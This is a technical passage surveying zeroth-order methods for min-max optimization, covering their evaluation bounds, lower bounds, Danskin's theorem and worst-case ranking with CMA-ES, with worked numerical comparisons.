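Because κ² now multiplies only d₂, the method suits problems with many design variables and few uncertain ones. In the docking problem, d₁ = 99 and d₂ = 2, so with κ = 10 and ε = 0.01 the two terms in brackets are 99 and 92. However, the constants increase the inner search's share of the evaluations. The proof guarantees only that each ascent step reduces δ by a factor of 1 − 1/(12κ). At that rate, cutting the squared error to a ten-thousandth takes about 1,100 ascent steps for κ = 10. Near-optimal inner searches can be much faster, for example if f is quadratic in y.

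### Sampled data and variance reduction

If f is an average over random data ξ, Wang and colleagues average on the order of d/ε² samples per estimate, which raises the bounds for both methods from 1/ε² to 1/ε⁴. The extra factor disappears under the strong growth condition,

E‖∇f(x, y; ξ)‖² ≤ ρ‖∇f(x, y)‖²,

which they assume for both players' gradients. It makes sampling noise behave like the noise from random directions, in that both vanish with the gradient. Models with enough parameters to fit every data point can come close to this.

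Without that condition, variance reduction can save part of the cost. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Free Minimax Optimization*, a different team from the one behind ZO-AGDA, use it in ZO-VRGDA. Write z for (x, y) and v for the current gradient estimate. After a move from z to z′, the method updates the estimate instead of replacing it:

v′ = v + ĝ(z′) − ĝ(z),

with the same samples and directions at both points. If z′ is close to z, most of the noise in the two estimates cancels, and a small batch is enough. Errors still accumulate, so the method periodically computes a fresh estimate from a large batch, with central differences along every coordinate.

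With d = d₁ + d₂, the theorem's settings lead to two main costs:

- **Updates.** There are about κ/ε² steps in x, each with about κ ascent steps, and every ascent step uses on the order of κd/ε evaluations. The product is κ³d/ε³.
- **Fresh estimates.** The method computes one every 1/ε steps in x, so about κ/ε times. Each uses κ²/ε² samples and on the order of d evaluations per sample, which again gives κ³d/ε³.

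The bound is κd/ε³ in the paper's abstract but κ³d/ε³ in its theorem. The theorem's bound is smaller than that of the stochastic version of ZO-GDMSA by a factor of 1/ε but larger by a factor of κ, so it is better only if ε is below about 1/κ. The method also needs stronger assumptions, namely that the gradients for individual samples are Lipschitz on average and that f is concave in y for every sample.

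If f is an average over a fixed set of n data points and n ≥ κ², the leading term of the bound is κ²d√n/ε². Running ZO-GDMSA on the full average would take n single-sample evaluations for each value of f. For n = 10,000, variance reduction therefore cuts the part of the bound from the search over y by a factor of about 100.

Tengyu Xu and colleagues compared the three stochastic methods on the distributionally robust problem with three data sets. ZO-VRGDA needed far fewer evaluations than the other two. Its batches were a tenth the size of theirs, as the theory suggests for ε = 0.1. But ZO-GDA ran with an x-step of 0.001, a tenth of the step that Wang and colleagues had used for it, which may explain part of its slow progress. A second experiment varied the number of ascent steps per x-step from 5 to 100. As the number increased, convergence became faster at first and then slower, because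 finding a better worst case eventually takes more evaluations than it saves.

Acc-ZOMDA, a momentum method from 2020, has an evaluation bound of κ³d^1.5/ε³. Tengyu Xu and colleagues object that its measure of progress does not always imply a stationary point, and that its proof assumes the variance of the zeroth-order estimates stays below a constant. Zi Xu and colleagues make the same assumption for a variance-reduced version of ZO-AGDA, which needs on the order of 1/ε³ evaluations under the PL condition. When the estimates use random directions, this variance grows with d and with the squared gradient norm, so the assumed constant hides part of the dependence on dimension.

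All these results require the solver to use the same ξ at both points of a difference. Independent errors at the two points could swamp the estimates because the smoothing radii are tiny, about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

### The bounds side by side

The table gives upper bounds up to constant factors, with d = d₁ + d₂ and L fixed. "Sampled" means that each evaluation uses a random data point, which the solver can reuse. The bounds for ZO-Min-Max leave out κ.

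| Method | Function values | Evaluations | Gradient measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-Min-Max | Exact | d/ε⁴ | Projected gradients of f |
| ZO-GDA | Exact | κ⁵d/ε² | ∇F |
| ZO-AGDA | Exact | (κd₁ + κ³d₂)/ε² | ∇F |
| ZO-GDMSA | Exact | κ(d₁ + κd₂ log(1/ε))/ε² | ∇F |
| ZO-Min-Max | Sampled | d/ε⁶ | Projected gradients of f |
| ZO-GDA, stochastic | Sampled | κ⁵d/ε⁴ | ∇F |
| ZO-GDMSA, stochastic | Sampled | κ(d₁ + κd₂ log(1/ε))/ε⁴ | ∇F |
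| ZO-VRGDA | Sampled | κ³d/ε³ | ∇F |

With κ = 10, d₁ = d₂ = 100, ε = 0.01 and all constants set to 1, the bounds with exact values are 2 × 10¹¹ for ZO-GDA, 10⁹ for ZO-AGDA and 5 × 10⁸ for ZO-GDMSA. With sampled values, they are 2 × 10¹⁵ for ZO-GDA, 5 × 10¹² for ZO-GDMSA and 2 × 10¹¹ for ZO-VRGDA.

The guarantees also differ in which point they cover. For ZO-GDA and ZO-GDMSA, some iterate is ε-stationary on average, but the theorems do not identify which one. For ZO-Min-Max and ZO-VRGDA, the guarantee covers the iterate the algorithm returns, which is chosen at random. Finding the best iterate would require estimating ∇F at many candidates, each with its own search over y.

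### How κ hides the interaction

The coupling between x and y enters these bounds implicitly, through κ. In the running example with curvatures of 1 and coupling b, κ grows like b. A bound with κ⁵ therefore grows like b⁵, although simultaneous GDA needs only on the order of b² log(1/ε) steps. At b = 10, κ⁵ is about 100,000, while 1 + b² is 101. At b = 100, the two differ by a factor of a million. The bounds in the table treat L as fixed, but L also grows like b here, so the theorem's full bound is even looser.

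The step sizes show the same gap. At b = 10, ZO-GDA's theorem sets an x-step size of 9 × 10⁻¹¹. Even with exact gradients, x would need about 110 million steps to shrink by a factor of e, while GDA with equal step sizes of 1/(1 + b²) needs about 200.

ZO-GDMSA does much better on this function. Its x-step is 1/(12L_F), and L_F is close to the true curvature of F, so x shrinks by a factor of e in about 13 steps for b = 10 and in about 12 for very large b. The coupling affects only the inner search, where the step 1/(6L) is about b times smaller than the curvature in y requires. The number of ascent steps therefore grows like b, while the bound allows for κ², or b². A step chosen from the curvature in y alone would remove this factor of b.

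But κ can also be large without any coupling. If f is the sum of a function of x and a function of y, the error in y does not affect x. Uneven curvature in y can still make κ 1,000, and ZO-GDA's bound then contains a factor of 10¹⁵.

Separate constants would distinguish these cases. Let L_xy be the largest coupling, meaning the fastest rate at which ∇_x f changes with y, and let L_yy be the Lipschitz constant of ∇_y f in y alone. The condition number within y is then κ_y = L_yy/τ. Three changes to the outline of the proof follow:

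- The worst case moves at most L_xy/τ times as far as x, instead of κ times.
- A tracking error of length r changes the gradient in x by at most L_xy r, instead of Lr.
- With ascent steps of order 1/L_yy, tracking errors fade over about κ_y steps, instead of κ.

Tracking then limits the x-step to order τ/(κ_y L_xy²), instead of 1/(κ²L). In the running example this is 1/b², the same order as the limit for GDA with equal steps. The restriction disappears when there is no coupling. The published bounds are valid for all functions with a given κ, but are poor predictions of how one problem with known coupling will behave.

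The dependence on ε differs because the running example is strongly convex in x, whereas the bounds with 1/ε² also have to cover functions F with long, nearly flat slopes, where gradient steps make little progress.

### Functions that are only concave in y

If f is concave in y but neither strongly concave nor PL, F can have kinks, so ∇F cannot be used as a measure everywhere. *Derivative-free Alternating Projection Algorithms for General Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2021) treats this case with ZO-AGP, which uses alternating projected steps. According to Zi Xu and colleagues, ZO-AGP needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations with d₁ + d₂ evaluations each.

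A rough calculation with ZO-GDMSA leads to nearly the same count. Suppose that the range of y has diameter D, and subtract the penalty

(ε/(2D)) ‖y − y₀‖²

from f, where y₀ is some fixed point in the range. The new function is strongly concave with τ = ε/D, and its gradient in y differs from the original by at most ε. A point where both of its projected gradients are at most ε is therefore 2ε-stationary for the original f. For small ε, the condition number is about LD/ε. Substituting this into the bound for ZO-GDMSA, with L and D fixed, gives

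d₁/ε³ + d₂ log(1/ε)/ε⁴.

This calculation requires coordinate differences in the inner search because the domain of y now has a boundary. Once κ depends on the target accuracy, a higher power of κ greatly increases the bound. The same substitution in ZO-GDA's bound gives d/ε⁷, which is a million times d/ε⁴ when ε = 0.01.

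## What no method can avoid

The evaluation counts so far are upper bounds, and some of them, such as ZO-GDA's κ⁵ dependence, reflect the proof technique more than the difficulty of the problem. Lower bounds are needed to show how many evaluations are unavoidable. A lower bound is proved for a given class of functions, accuracy and oracle (the rule for what a query returns). It means that every method needs at least a certain number of queries to reach that accuracy on some function in the class. The hard function can differ from method to method, and many other functions in the class may be easy.

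Most lower-bound proofs use a function with some unknown feature and limit how much each query can reveal about it. The simplest example is a linear function of d variables. It has d + 1 unknown coefficients, and each exact value gives one equation for them. After d values, infinitely many linear functions with different slopes still fit. If the oracle returns the gradient as well as the value, one query is enough to determine the function.

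### From values to gradients and back

For a smooth function f with d₁ variables in x and d₂ in y, forward differences can approximate both gradients to any desired accuracy from d + 1 exact function values, where d = d₁ + d₂. A first-order method that needs N gradient queries and tolerates small errors in the answers therefore becomes a zeroth-order method with (d + 1)N evaluations. Conversely, an oracle that returns f and both gradients is at least as informative as one that returns only f, so a lower bound for the first oracle also holds for the second. First-order and zeroth-order complexity therefore differ by a factor of at most about d.

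This conversion has two limits. First, rounding and especially independent noise limit how small the error can get. Second, many of the lower bounds cover only zero-respecting methods, which change a variable only if some earlier gradient had a nonzero entry for it. Coordinate differences break this rule immediately because they perturb every variable, so such a bound applies to methods that use function values only after a further argument extends it to arbitrary methods.

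It is harder to tell whether the factor d is necessary. If a problem needs at least d function values and at least N gradients, these bounds imply only that it needs at least max(d, N) function values, not dN. Xia and Yuan (2026) point out in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* that a solver might learn the useful directions once and reuse them for the rest of the run.

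Quadratic functions allow exactly that. A quadratic in d variables has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients, so that many exact values determine it, and the solver can then compute the minimum without further queries. Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, show that for convex quadratics whose minimiser lies within a distance R of the origin, the best possible number of evaluations is of order

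d · min{d, √(LR²/ε)}.

The square root is the number of gradients an accelerated method needs. So the factor d is unavoidable until that number reaches d, when recovering all the coefficients takes fewer function evaluations.

For nonconvex functions in high dimension, reuse does not help. Xia and Yuan prove that finding a point with gradient length at most ε takes at least on the order of d/ε² exact function values, even for randomised methods, while gradient descent needs 1/ε² gradients. Their hard function has about 1/ε² stages, each with its own hidden direction. The solver cannot reach an approximately stationary point until it has completed every stage, and queries at one stage do not reveal the directions of later ones, so it needs about d values per stage. The theorem requires d to be at least of order (1/ε²) log(1/ε). Docking has 99 parameters, so 1/ε² alone exceeds d once ε is below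 0.1.

If values come from random samples that the solver can reuse, the bound becomes d/ε⁴. ZO-VRGDA's 1/ε³ does not contradict it, because that method assumes the gradients of individual samples are Lipschitz on average.

Both bounds also apply to min-max problems. Let f(x, y) = g(x) − ‖y‖²/2, where g is the hard function. The maximum over y is always at y = 0, so F equals g. No method can therefore avoid the term d₁/ε² in the counts for nonconvex–strongly-concave problems when d₁ is large.

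### The price of interaction

Zhang, Hong and Zhang (2019), in *On Lower Iteration Complexity Bounds for the Convex Concave Saddle Point Problems*, prove that first-order methods for strongly convex–concave problems need at least on the order of

√(κ_x + κ_xy² + κ_y) · log(1/ε)

gradient queries in the worst case, where κ_x, κ_y and κ_xy are the condition numbers of Lee and colleagues. With curvatures of 1 and a coupling of strength b, the square root is about b.

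The running example with coupling b xᵀy is not itself hard, since two GDA steps of the right unequal sizes solve it. The hard function has a matrix in the coupling term:

f(x, y) = ‖x‖²/2 + (b/2) xᵀAy − ‖y‖²/2 − pᵀy.

The matrix A is symmetric with norm at most 2, and A² has nonzero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. Only the first entry of the vector p is nonzero. If the method starts from zero, the first gradient changes only y₁. To reach y₂, this change has to pass through A into x and back through A into y, which takes two queries. After 2k queries, at most the first k entries of y can be nonzero. When b is large, the entries of the saddle point shrink slowly, each being about 1 − 2/b times the one before, so the squared distance to the solution is still at least about e^(−4k/b)/16 times its starting value. In the long run, reducing it by a factor of e takes at least about b/2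 queries.

This argument assumes that each new point is a combination of earlier points and gradients. Zhang, Hong and Zhang extend the result, with a smaller constant, to other deterministic first-order methods by rotating the variables in a way that depends on the method.

For b = 100, the bound is about 50 queries per factor of e. Simultaneous GDA with equal steps needs about 10,000 on this function, because the largest singular value of A is close to 2 when there are many variables. The earlier calculation for alternating GDA applies to each singular value separately and gives about 100 queries with steps of size 1/b, so alternating GDA is within a factor of two of the best possible here. Extragradient also needs on the order of b queries instead of b². In the general case, both methods need more queries than the bound. Uneven curvature within a player's own problem enters the bound only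 as √κ_x or √κ_y, and separate runs of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method attain this dependence when there is no coupling. Zhang, Hong and Zhang knew of no method that matches their bound for every combination of the three condition numbers.

An optimal method converted to use function values needs on the order of db log(1/ε) evaluations. The best lower bound proved directly for function values is weaker. Dorn and colleagues consider quadratics with d variables per player, where the solver knows the curvatures but not the coupling matrix. They prove that any method, randomised or not, needs at least on the order of d · min{d, √b} exact values. The dependence on the coupling therefore lies between √b and b.

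The cap at d² again comes from the number of evaluations needed to recover the coefficients. For d = 20, a function of this kind has 441 unknown coefficients, so 441 function values determine the saddle point exactly, however large b is. Extragradient with coordinate differences took 7,000 evaluations at b = 100. Recovering the coefficients this way works only if f is quadratic. The lower bound also has very small constants. For d = 20 and b = 100, it is at most four evaluations. The bound describes how the number of evaluations grows, but it isn't a useful estimate for a particular problem.

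Gradients for one player do not remove the need for function values for the other. Dorn and colleagues consider f(x, y) = (μ_x/2)‖x‖² − g(y), where μ_x is the curvature in x. The gradient in x contains no information about g, so even unlimited queries to that gradient do not change the number of function values needed for y. The same holds with the roles exchanged, which is the one-sided case of Liu and colleagues.

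### Nonconvex problems with a concave inner problem

For nonconvex–strongly-concave problems, the lower bound is on the order of √κ/ε² gradient queries. Li, Tian and colleagues prove it for zero-respecting methods in *Complexity Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Min-Max Optimization*, using two kinds of chain. The main chain has about 1/ε² links, made of the variables being minimised over, and the method can't find an ε-stationary point of F until it reaches the end. Between consecutive links is a side chain of y-variables, along which the solution shrinks by a factor of (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) per link. A side chain can therefore have about √κ links before the solution becomes too small to matter. Each gradient query extends the method's reach by one link, so the number of queries needed is on the order of the product of the two lengths.

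First-order methods match this bound up to logarithmic factors. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (Zhang, Xu and So, 2026) removes the logarithms from the leading term, for stationarity of both F and f, using an extragradient method with momentum in y. When gradients are noisy, the lower bound depends more strongly on the condition number κ. *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and Yang, 2026) raises it from κ^(1/3)/ε⁴ to κ/ε⁴, which existing methods attain.

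If f is only concave in y, F can have kinks, so a common measure is the gradient of the Moreau envelope,

min over z of [F(z) + L‖x − z‖²],

which is a smoothed version of F. For f = xy with y between −1 and 1, where F(x) = |x|, this gradient is 2x near the kink, so a point counts as ε-stationary if |x| ≤ ε/2.

In autumn 2026, several groups settled how many gradient queries nonconvex-concave problems require. *Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Pan, Zheng and Li, 2026) proves that every deterministic first-order method needs on the order of 1/ε³ queries for stationarity of the envelope and 1/ε^2.5 for stationarity of f, and gives a method that attains both. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) independently proves the 1/ε³ bound for zero-respecting methods. Zhang, Xu and So reach both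 rates with at most three gradient evaluations per iteration and no inner loop. The lower bounds of Pan and colleagues also hold for deterministic methods that use only function values, because their oracle returns the value of f along with its gradients and their result covers all deterministic methods.

The penalty argument used for ZO-GDMSA explains the two exponents. For stationarity of f, it gives a condition number κ of about LD/ε, where D is the diameter of y's range, so √κ/ε² becomes a multiple of 1/ε^2.5. Stationarity of the envelope requires a smaller penalty, because the penalty may change F by only about ε²/L. Strong concavity must then fall to about ε²/(LD²), which raises κ to L²D²/ε² and makes √κ/ε² a multiple of 1/ε³. At ε = 0.01, the choice of measure changes the count by a factor of ten.

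### Noisy values and the square of the dimension

When every evaluation has fresh noise, the conversion from values to gradients breaks down and the dimension costs more. The sharpest results concern minimisation. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Rates for Highly Smooth Strongly Convex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, consider strongly convex functions with bounded curvature and Gaussian noise of variance 1. The functions also have smoothness of order β, where β = 3 means that the Hessian is Lipschitz, β = 4 that the third derivatives are, and so on. Extra smoothness helps because the solver can combine differences at several radii so that more of the bias cancels, and can then use larger radii, which reduces the effect of the noise. For every fixed β above 2, the best possible number of evaluations is on the order of

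d² ε^(−β/(β−1)).

The exponent of 1/ε falls from 1.5 at β = 3 towards 1 as β grows, but the factor d² remains. Earlier lower bounds had left open whether the exponent of d could also fall towards 1.

The hard functions are all equal to ‖x‖² outside a ball of radius h. Inside it, they have a small additional slope along a hidden direction s/√d, where each entry of s is +1 or −1. The slope is of size h^(β−1), as large as the smoothness condition permits. The count then follows in three steps:

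1. Flipping the sign s_i changes the value at x by at most a multiple of h^(β−1)|x_i|/√d. A query can make this large for one coordinate, but the squares of the d changes add up to at most a multiple of h^(2β)/d, because ‖x‖ ≤ h.
2. With noise of variance 1, the information in a query is proportional to those squares. On average, each of the d signs receives on the order of h^(2β)/d² per query, so learning most of them takes on the order of d²/h^(2β) queries.
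3. A solver that gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong misses the minimum by about h^(2β−2). Setting this equal to ε gives the formula above.

Loginov and colleagues independently prove the same d² dependence. They also show that the power of d falls to between 3/2 and 5/3, depending on β, under a stronger Lipschitz condition on f. This condition limits the sum of the squared entries of the derivative array, instead of the largest effect along any set of directions.

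Adding −‖y‖²/2 to such a function extends the d² lower bound to strongly convex–concave problems. The matching upper bound does not carry over, because it covers only minimization, with no maximization over y and no coupling between x and y. The d² lower bound also requires fresh noise at each query. If the solver can reuse a random sample at several points, as in the d/ε⁴ bound of Xia and Yuan, a factor of d is enough.

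### Exponentially many queries without concavity

All the lower bounds so far are polynomial. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that without convexity in x or concavity in y, no method can guarantee a solution in polynomially many queries, even under conditions that favour the solver. Both x and y range over the cube [0, 1]^d, f takes values between −1 and 1, and f and its gradient are Lipschitz with constant 1. The solver may query f and its gradient, with unlimited computation between queries. It only has to find a pair (x, y) at which neither player can gain more than ε, to first order, by moving any one of its variables within [0, 1]. Every local saddle point meets this condition. Some functions still require at least 2^(d^c) queries for a fixed c > 0, when ε shrinks like a suitable power of 1/d.

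The proof starts from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map Φ of a cube into itself has a point with Φ(z) = z. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis showed in 1989 that finding such a point, even approximately, can take exponentially many queries to Φ. The basic building block of the min-max problem is

H(x, y) = ⟨Φ(m) − m, y − x⟩, with m = (x + y)/2.

When x and y coincide, the gradient of H in y is Φ(m) − m and the gradient in x is its negative. Descent in x and ascent in y then both move towards Φ(m), and they stop only at a fixed point of Φ.

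But x and y can drift apart, and the players might then stop at a point that gives no information about Φ. Bernasconi and colleagues therefore connect many copies of H into a circuit. At each node, the distance between x and y encodes a bit, 0 if they are close and 1 if they are far apart. Logic gates use these bits to switch the copies of H at other nodes on or off, and some gates call a hidden Boolean function. They prove that every approximate stationary point contains either a fixed point of Φ or a set of bits that satisfies all the gates. Φ is built from the same circuit, so either outcome solves the circuit. Solving it takes exponentially many calls to the hidden function, but one query to f or its gradient needs only polynomially many, so any method that finds an approximate stationary point must make exponentially many queries. The same argument applies to methods that use derivatives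 up to any fixed order.

This is consistent with the polynomial bounds for strongly concave problems. In those problems, each accurate step on x lowers F by a guaranteed amount until the norm of its gradient is at most ε, and F is bounded below. The hard functions have no such measure of progress. They are far from concave in y, and some copies of H come with a term proportional to +‖x − y‖², which is convex in y.

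The theorem's lower bound also becomes large only when the number of variables d is very large. A circuit with m nodes requires on the order of 2^(m^(1/3)) calls, up to a constant in the exponent, but leads to a min-max problem with about m¹² variables per player, so the exponent grows only like d^(1/36). With the constants in the proof, even the smallest instance has more than 10⁶⁰ variables. The result rules out an efficient method for the whole class, but it does not mean that a docking problem with 99 controller parameters is hard. It also leaves open the case of fixed accuracy. For each constant ε, there may still be a method whose number of queries is polynomial in d, with a degree that grows as ε shrinks.

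### How far zeroth-order methods are from the bounds

For convex–concave problems on bounded ranges, zeroth-order methods already achieve the evaluation count expected from conversion. Extragradient needs on the order of 1/ε gradients, which is optimal, and *Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Smooth Saddle-Point Problems* (2020) gives a method that needs on the order of d/ε exact function values, where d is the number of variables. The table compares the classes with other constants fixed, and its third column is the second multiplied by d.

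| Problem class | Gradient queries needed | Evaluations after conversion | Evaluations of a zeroth-order method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex–concave, coupling b | b log(1/ε) | db log(1/ε) | db² log(1/ε), simultaneous GDA |
| Convex–concave | 1/ε | d/ε | d/ε |
| Nonconvex–strongly-concave | √κ/ε² | d√κ/ε² | κ(d₁ + κd₂ log(1/ε))/ε², ZO-GDMSA |
| Nonconvex–concave, stationarity of f | 1/ε^2.5 | d/ε^2.5 | d/ε⁴, ZO-AGP |

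With κ = 10, d₁ = d₂ = 100, ε = 0.01 and all constants set to 1, conversion needs about 6 million evaluations for a nonconvex–strongly-concave problem, compared with 500 million for ZO-GDMSA. In the nonconvex–concave case, it needs 1,000 times fewer evaluations than ZO-AGP, though the two results use slightly different measures of stationarity. These gaps come from building zeroth-order methods on plain descent and ascent steps when faster first-order methods exist, rather than from the lack of gradients. Conversion would still require a proof that the faster methods tolerate small gradient errors, and it depends on exact function values and coordinate differences.

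Nobody has shown that conversion is the best use of function values either. In high dimension, the direct lower bounds on the number of exact function values are d√b for coupled quadratics, d/√ε for convex–concave problems and d₁/ε² for nonconvex ones. Each is below the corresponding entry in the third column. A method that extracts more information from its evaluations than a sequence of gradients, as coefficient recovery does for quadratics, could still close part of the gap.

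## Minimising the worst case directly

Gradient descent-ascent saves evaluations by never finishing the search for the worst case. The alternative is to nearly finish that search for each candidate x. The solver searches over y for a high value of f(x, y), uses that value as an estimate of F(x), and minimises these estimates over x. It does not look for a saddle point, so it can work on problems that have none.

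The inner search can underestimate F(x) but never overestimate it, because f(x, y) is at most F(x) for any y it returns. A candidate whose worst case the search misses therefore looks better than it is, and the outer minimisation tends to pick such candidates.

### Danskin's theorem

With forward differences along the coordinates, the gradient of F takes d + 1 inner searches, or 100 for the docking controller. Danskin's theorem of 1966 often reduces this to a single search. Assume that the range of y is closed and bounded, and that f and ∇_x f are continuous. The slope of F at x in any direction v is then

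F′(x; v) = max over all worst cases y for x of ⟨∇_x f(x, y), v⟩.

The slope is at least this large because F(x + tv) is at least f(x + tv, y) for every y, including each worst case for x. It is no larger because, for small t, every worst case for x + tv lies close to a worst case for x.

If x has a single worst case y, this reduces to ∇F(x) = ∇_x f(x, y), the special case used so far. The solver can find y once and estimate this gradient with y fixed, as ZO-GDMSA does.

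If x has several worst cases, F can have a kink. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2017 paper on training classifiers against worst-case inputs, derives a corollary that doesn't account for this. Under the corollary, for any worst case y, the negative gradient −∇_x f(x, y) is a descent direction for F unless it is zero. The earlier example without a saddle point, f = (x + y)²/2 with y between −1 and 1, is a counterexample. At x = 0, the gradients at its two worst cases, y = 1 and y = −1, are 1 and −1. For y = 1, the negative gradient points left, but moving x to −0.1 raises F from 0.5 to 0.605. The theorem itself correctly gives F′(0; v) = |v|, so F rises in both directions.

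A correct descent direction must account for all the worst cases. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a 2023 method that looks for the best weighted average of the gradients at several worst cases. In the example, equal weights give an average of zero, which correctly indicates that x = 0 is the minimum.

For functions that are convex in x, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version of the theorem in which the gradient at any one worst case is a subgradient of F, the slope of a line or plane that touches F from below. Subgradient steps can increase F, but they still converge to its minimum if the step sizes shrink suitably.

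The theorem does not guarantee this if the inner search stops at the wrong y. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that the resulting direction can be zero even when x is not optimal. In the example, this happens at y = −x, where both gradients of f are zero.

### Evolution strategies and Danskin's theorem

Al-Dujaili, Hemberg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Application of Danskin's Theorem to Derivative-Free Minimax Optimization*, combine the theorem with evolution strategies. These methods sample a population of points around a centre and move the centre towards the better ones. In the simplest version, with y held at a worst case, the move is proportional to

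−(1/(σλ)) Σ_i f(x + σε_i, y) ε_i,

where λ is the population size, σ the sampling distance and each ε_i a vector of standard normal numbers. This is a one-point Gaussian gradient estimate. It has the large noise of all one-point estimates, but the experiments reduce it by subtracting the population's average function value.

The full method, Reckless, repeats three operations:

1. Search for a worst case y for the current x, using an evolution strategy with restarts.
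2. Hold y fixed and run an evolution strategy to reduce f over x.
3. If the latest move of x makes an angle of 90 degrees or more with the previous one, restart from random x and y.

The method also keeps the best pair found so far. In its main comparisons, a budget of 100,000 evaluations allows 32 rounds, with about 1,560 evaluations for each player per round.

With that many evaluations, the second operation can move x much further than a small descent step would. In a low-dimensional problem it may take x to its best response, and Danskin's theorem does not cover such a long move. On the coupled quadratic ‖x‖²/2 + b xᵀy − ‖y‖²/2, the method would then alternate best responses, which diverges for b > 1. Since x changes direction every time, this triggers the restart rule even for b < 1, where the method would otherwise converge. Al-Dujaili and colleagues recognise that steps of the wrong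 size could lead to cycling, and study this by varying the share of the budget that goes to x. With large budgets, a share of 30% was the most reliable.

Reckless did especially well on the quadratic Σ_i [(x_i − 5)² − (y_i − 5)²], but this function has no coupling between x and y. Across six benchmark functions, the only statistically significant difference was its advantage over one of three coevolutionary algorithms. The result was clearer in a filter-design problem with nine design variables and one uncertain variable, where the worst-case error exceeded the reference optimum by a median of 4 × 10⁻¹³ for Reckless and 6 × 10⁻⁶ for the best competitor.

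### Ranking candidates by their worst case

*Black-Box Min–Max Continuous Optimization Using CMA-ES with Worst-case Ranking Approximation* (Miyagi, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) uses no gradients of F. Its outer search is CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which samples candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them by F, and moves the distribution's mean towards the best ones. It also adapts the covariance matrix so that later samples spread further in directions that have led to improvement.

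CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so replacing a positive F by 100F or √F leaves every step unchanged. The inner searches therefore only need to be accurate enough to rank the candidates roughly correctly, and the method saves evaluations by stopping them once they are.

The 2023 version maintains a pool of inner searches, each with its own candidate for the worst case and its own settings. With 20 variables per player, it has 12 outer candidates and a pool of 36 searches. One outer iteration works as follows:

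1. **Warm start.** Evaluate every candidate x against the y of every search in the pool, and continue the search whose y gives the highest value.
2. **Inner rounds.** Run the 12 chosen searches until each has improved its y once or has effectively converged.
3. **Early stopping.** Rank the candidates and compare the result with the ranking before the round. Stop if Kendall's τ exceeds 0.7, and otherwise run another round.
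4. **Update.** Put the improved searches back into the pool, and replace searches that no candidate has used for some time with random new ones.

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twelve candidates form 66 pairs, so τ > 0.7 allows at most nine disagreements. The rule only compares successive estimates, so if the inner searches barely progress, the ranking may stop changing while it is still wrong.

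Miyagi and colleagues test two inner searches for worst-case ranking approximation (WRA). WRA-CMA uses CMA-ES for y as well, and WRA-AGA uses gradient ascent with numerical gradients. The ascent doubles its step size after a success and halves it after a failure.

With CMA-ES as the inner search, each outer iteration takes at least 576 evaluations: 12 × 36 = 432 for the warm start and at least 144 for a round. Zeroth-order GDA with five random directions per player could take 48 steps with 576 evaluations.

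### Why strong coupling costs little

For the coupled quadratic, F(x) = (1 + b²)‖x‖²/2. A larger b makes F steeper by the same factor everywhere, so it does not change the candidates' ranking. Gradient descent on F would also avoid the slowdown, but its step size would have to shrink in proportion to 1/(1 + b²), and the solver is not given b. CMA-ES adapts its sampling distance without needing b.

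It is less obvious that the inner searches do not become more expensive, since the worst case y = bx moves faster when b is large. Miyagi and colleagues give an informal argument. Let σ be the current spread of the candidates in each coordinate:

1. Near the minimum, the values of F at two candidates typically differ by an amount proportional to (1 + b²)σ².
2. If the inner search returns y instead of bx, the estimate of F is too low by ‖y − bx‖²/2. To rank the candidates correctly, the search therefore has to come within about √(1 + b²) σ of the worst case, up to a constant.
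3. The outer distribution changes slowly, so the pool contains worst cases for similar candidates. These lie at a distance proportional to bσ from the new worst case.
4. If the inner search converges linearly, the number of evaluations it needs depends on the logarithm of the starting distance divided by the permitted error, which is a constant times b/√(1 + b²).

This ratio is 0.71 for b = 1, 0.995 for b = 10 and almost exactly 1 for b = 100. Strong coupling moves the worst case further, but it also makes the candidates easier to tell apart, so the number of inner evaluations per candidate approaches a constant.

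The number of outer iterations needed to bring x within a fixed distance of the minimum does not depend on b. The experiments instead require F to be within 10⁻⁶ of its minimum, so the permitted distance shrinks roughly like 1/b, which adds a term proportional to log b to the number of iterations. From the usual starting points, raising b from 1 to 100 should increase the number of outer iterations by about half. This agrees with the roughly logarithmic growth in the 2022 experiments.

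Several steps of the argument lack proofs. The convergence rate of CMA-ES is an empirical observation, although a simplified variant has a proven linear rate. Nobody has shown that a high Kendall's τ between successive rankings keeps the outer search converging, or that the pool always contains a suitable starting point. The argument also covers only coupling that is equally strong in all directions. For a general coupling term xᵀBy with unit curvatures, the Hessian of F is I + BBᵀ. If the singular values of B range from 0 to 100, the curvatures of F range from 1 to 10,001, and CMA-ES must first adapt its covariance matrix to this shape. The tests with b up to 100 do not measure how many evaluations this adaptation takes, because they all use B = bI.

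### The tests with increasing coupling

Miyagi and colleagues compared their two variants with ZO-Min-Max and Adversarial-CMA-ES. Adversarial-CMA-ES is the version of Akimoto's best-response method that searches with CMA-ES and adapts its step size. They used 20 variables per player, b = 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, and 20 trials per setting. A trial succeeded if F came within 10⁻⁶ of its minimum in at most 10⁷ evaluations.

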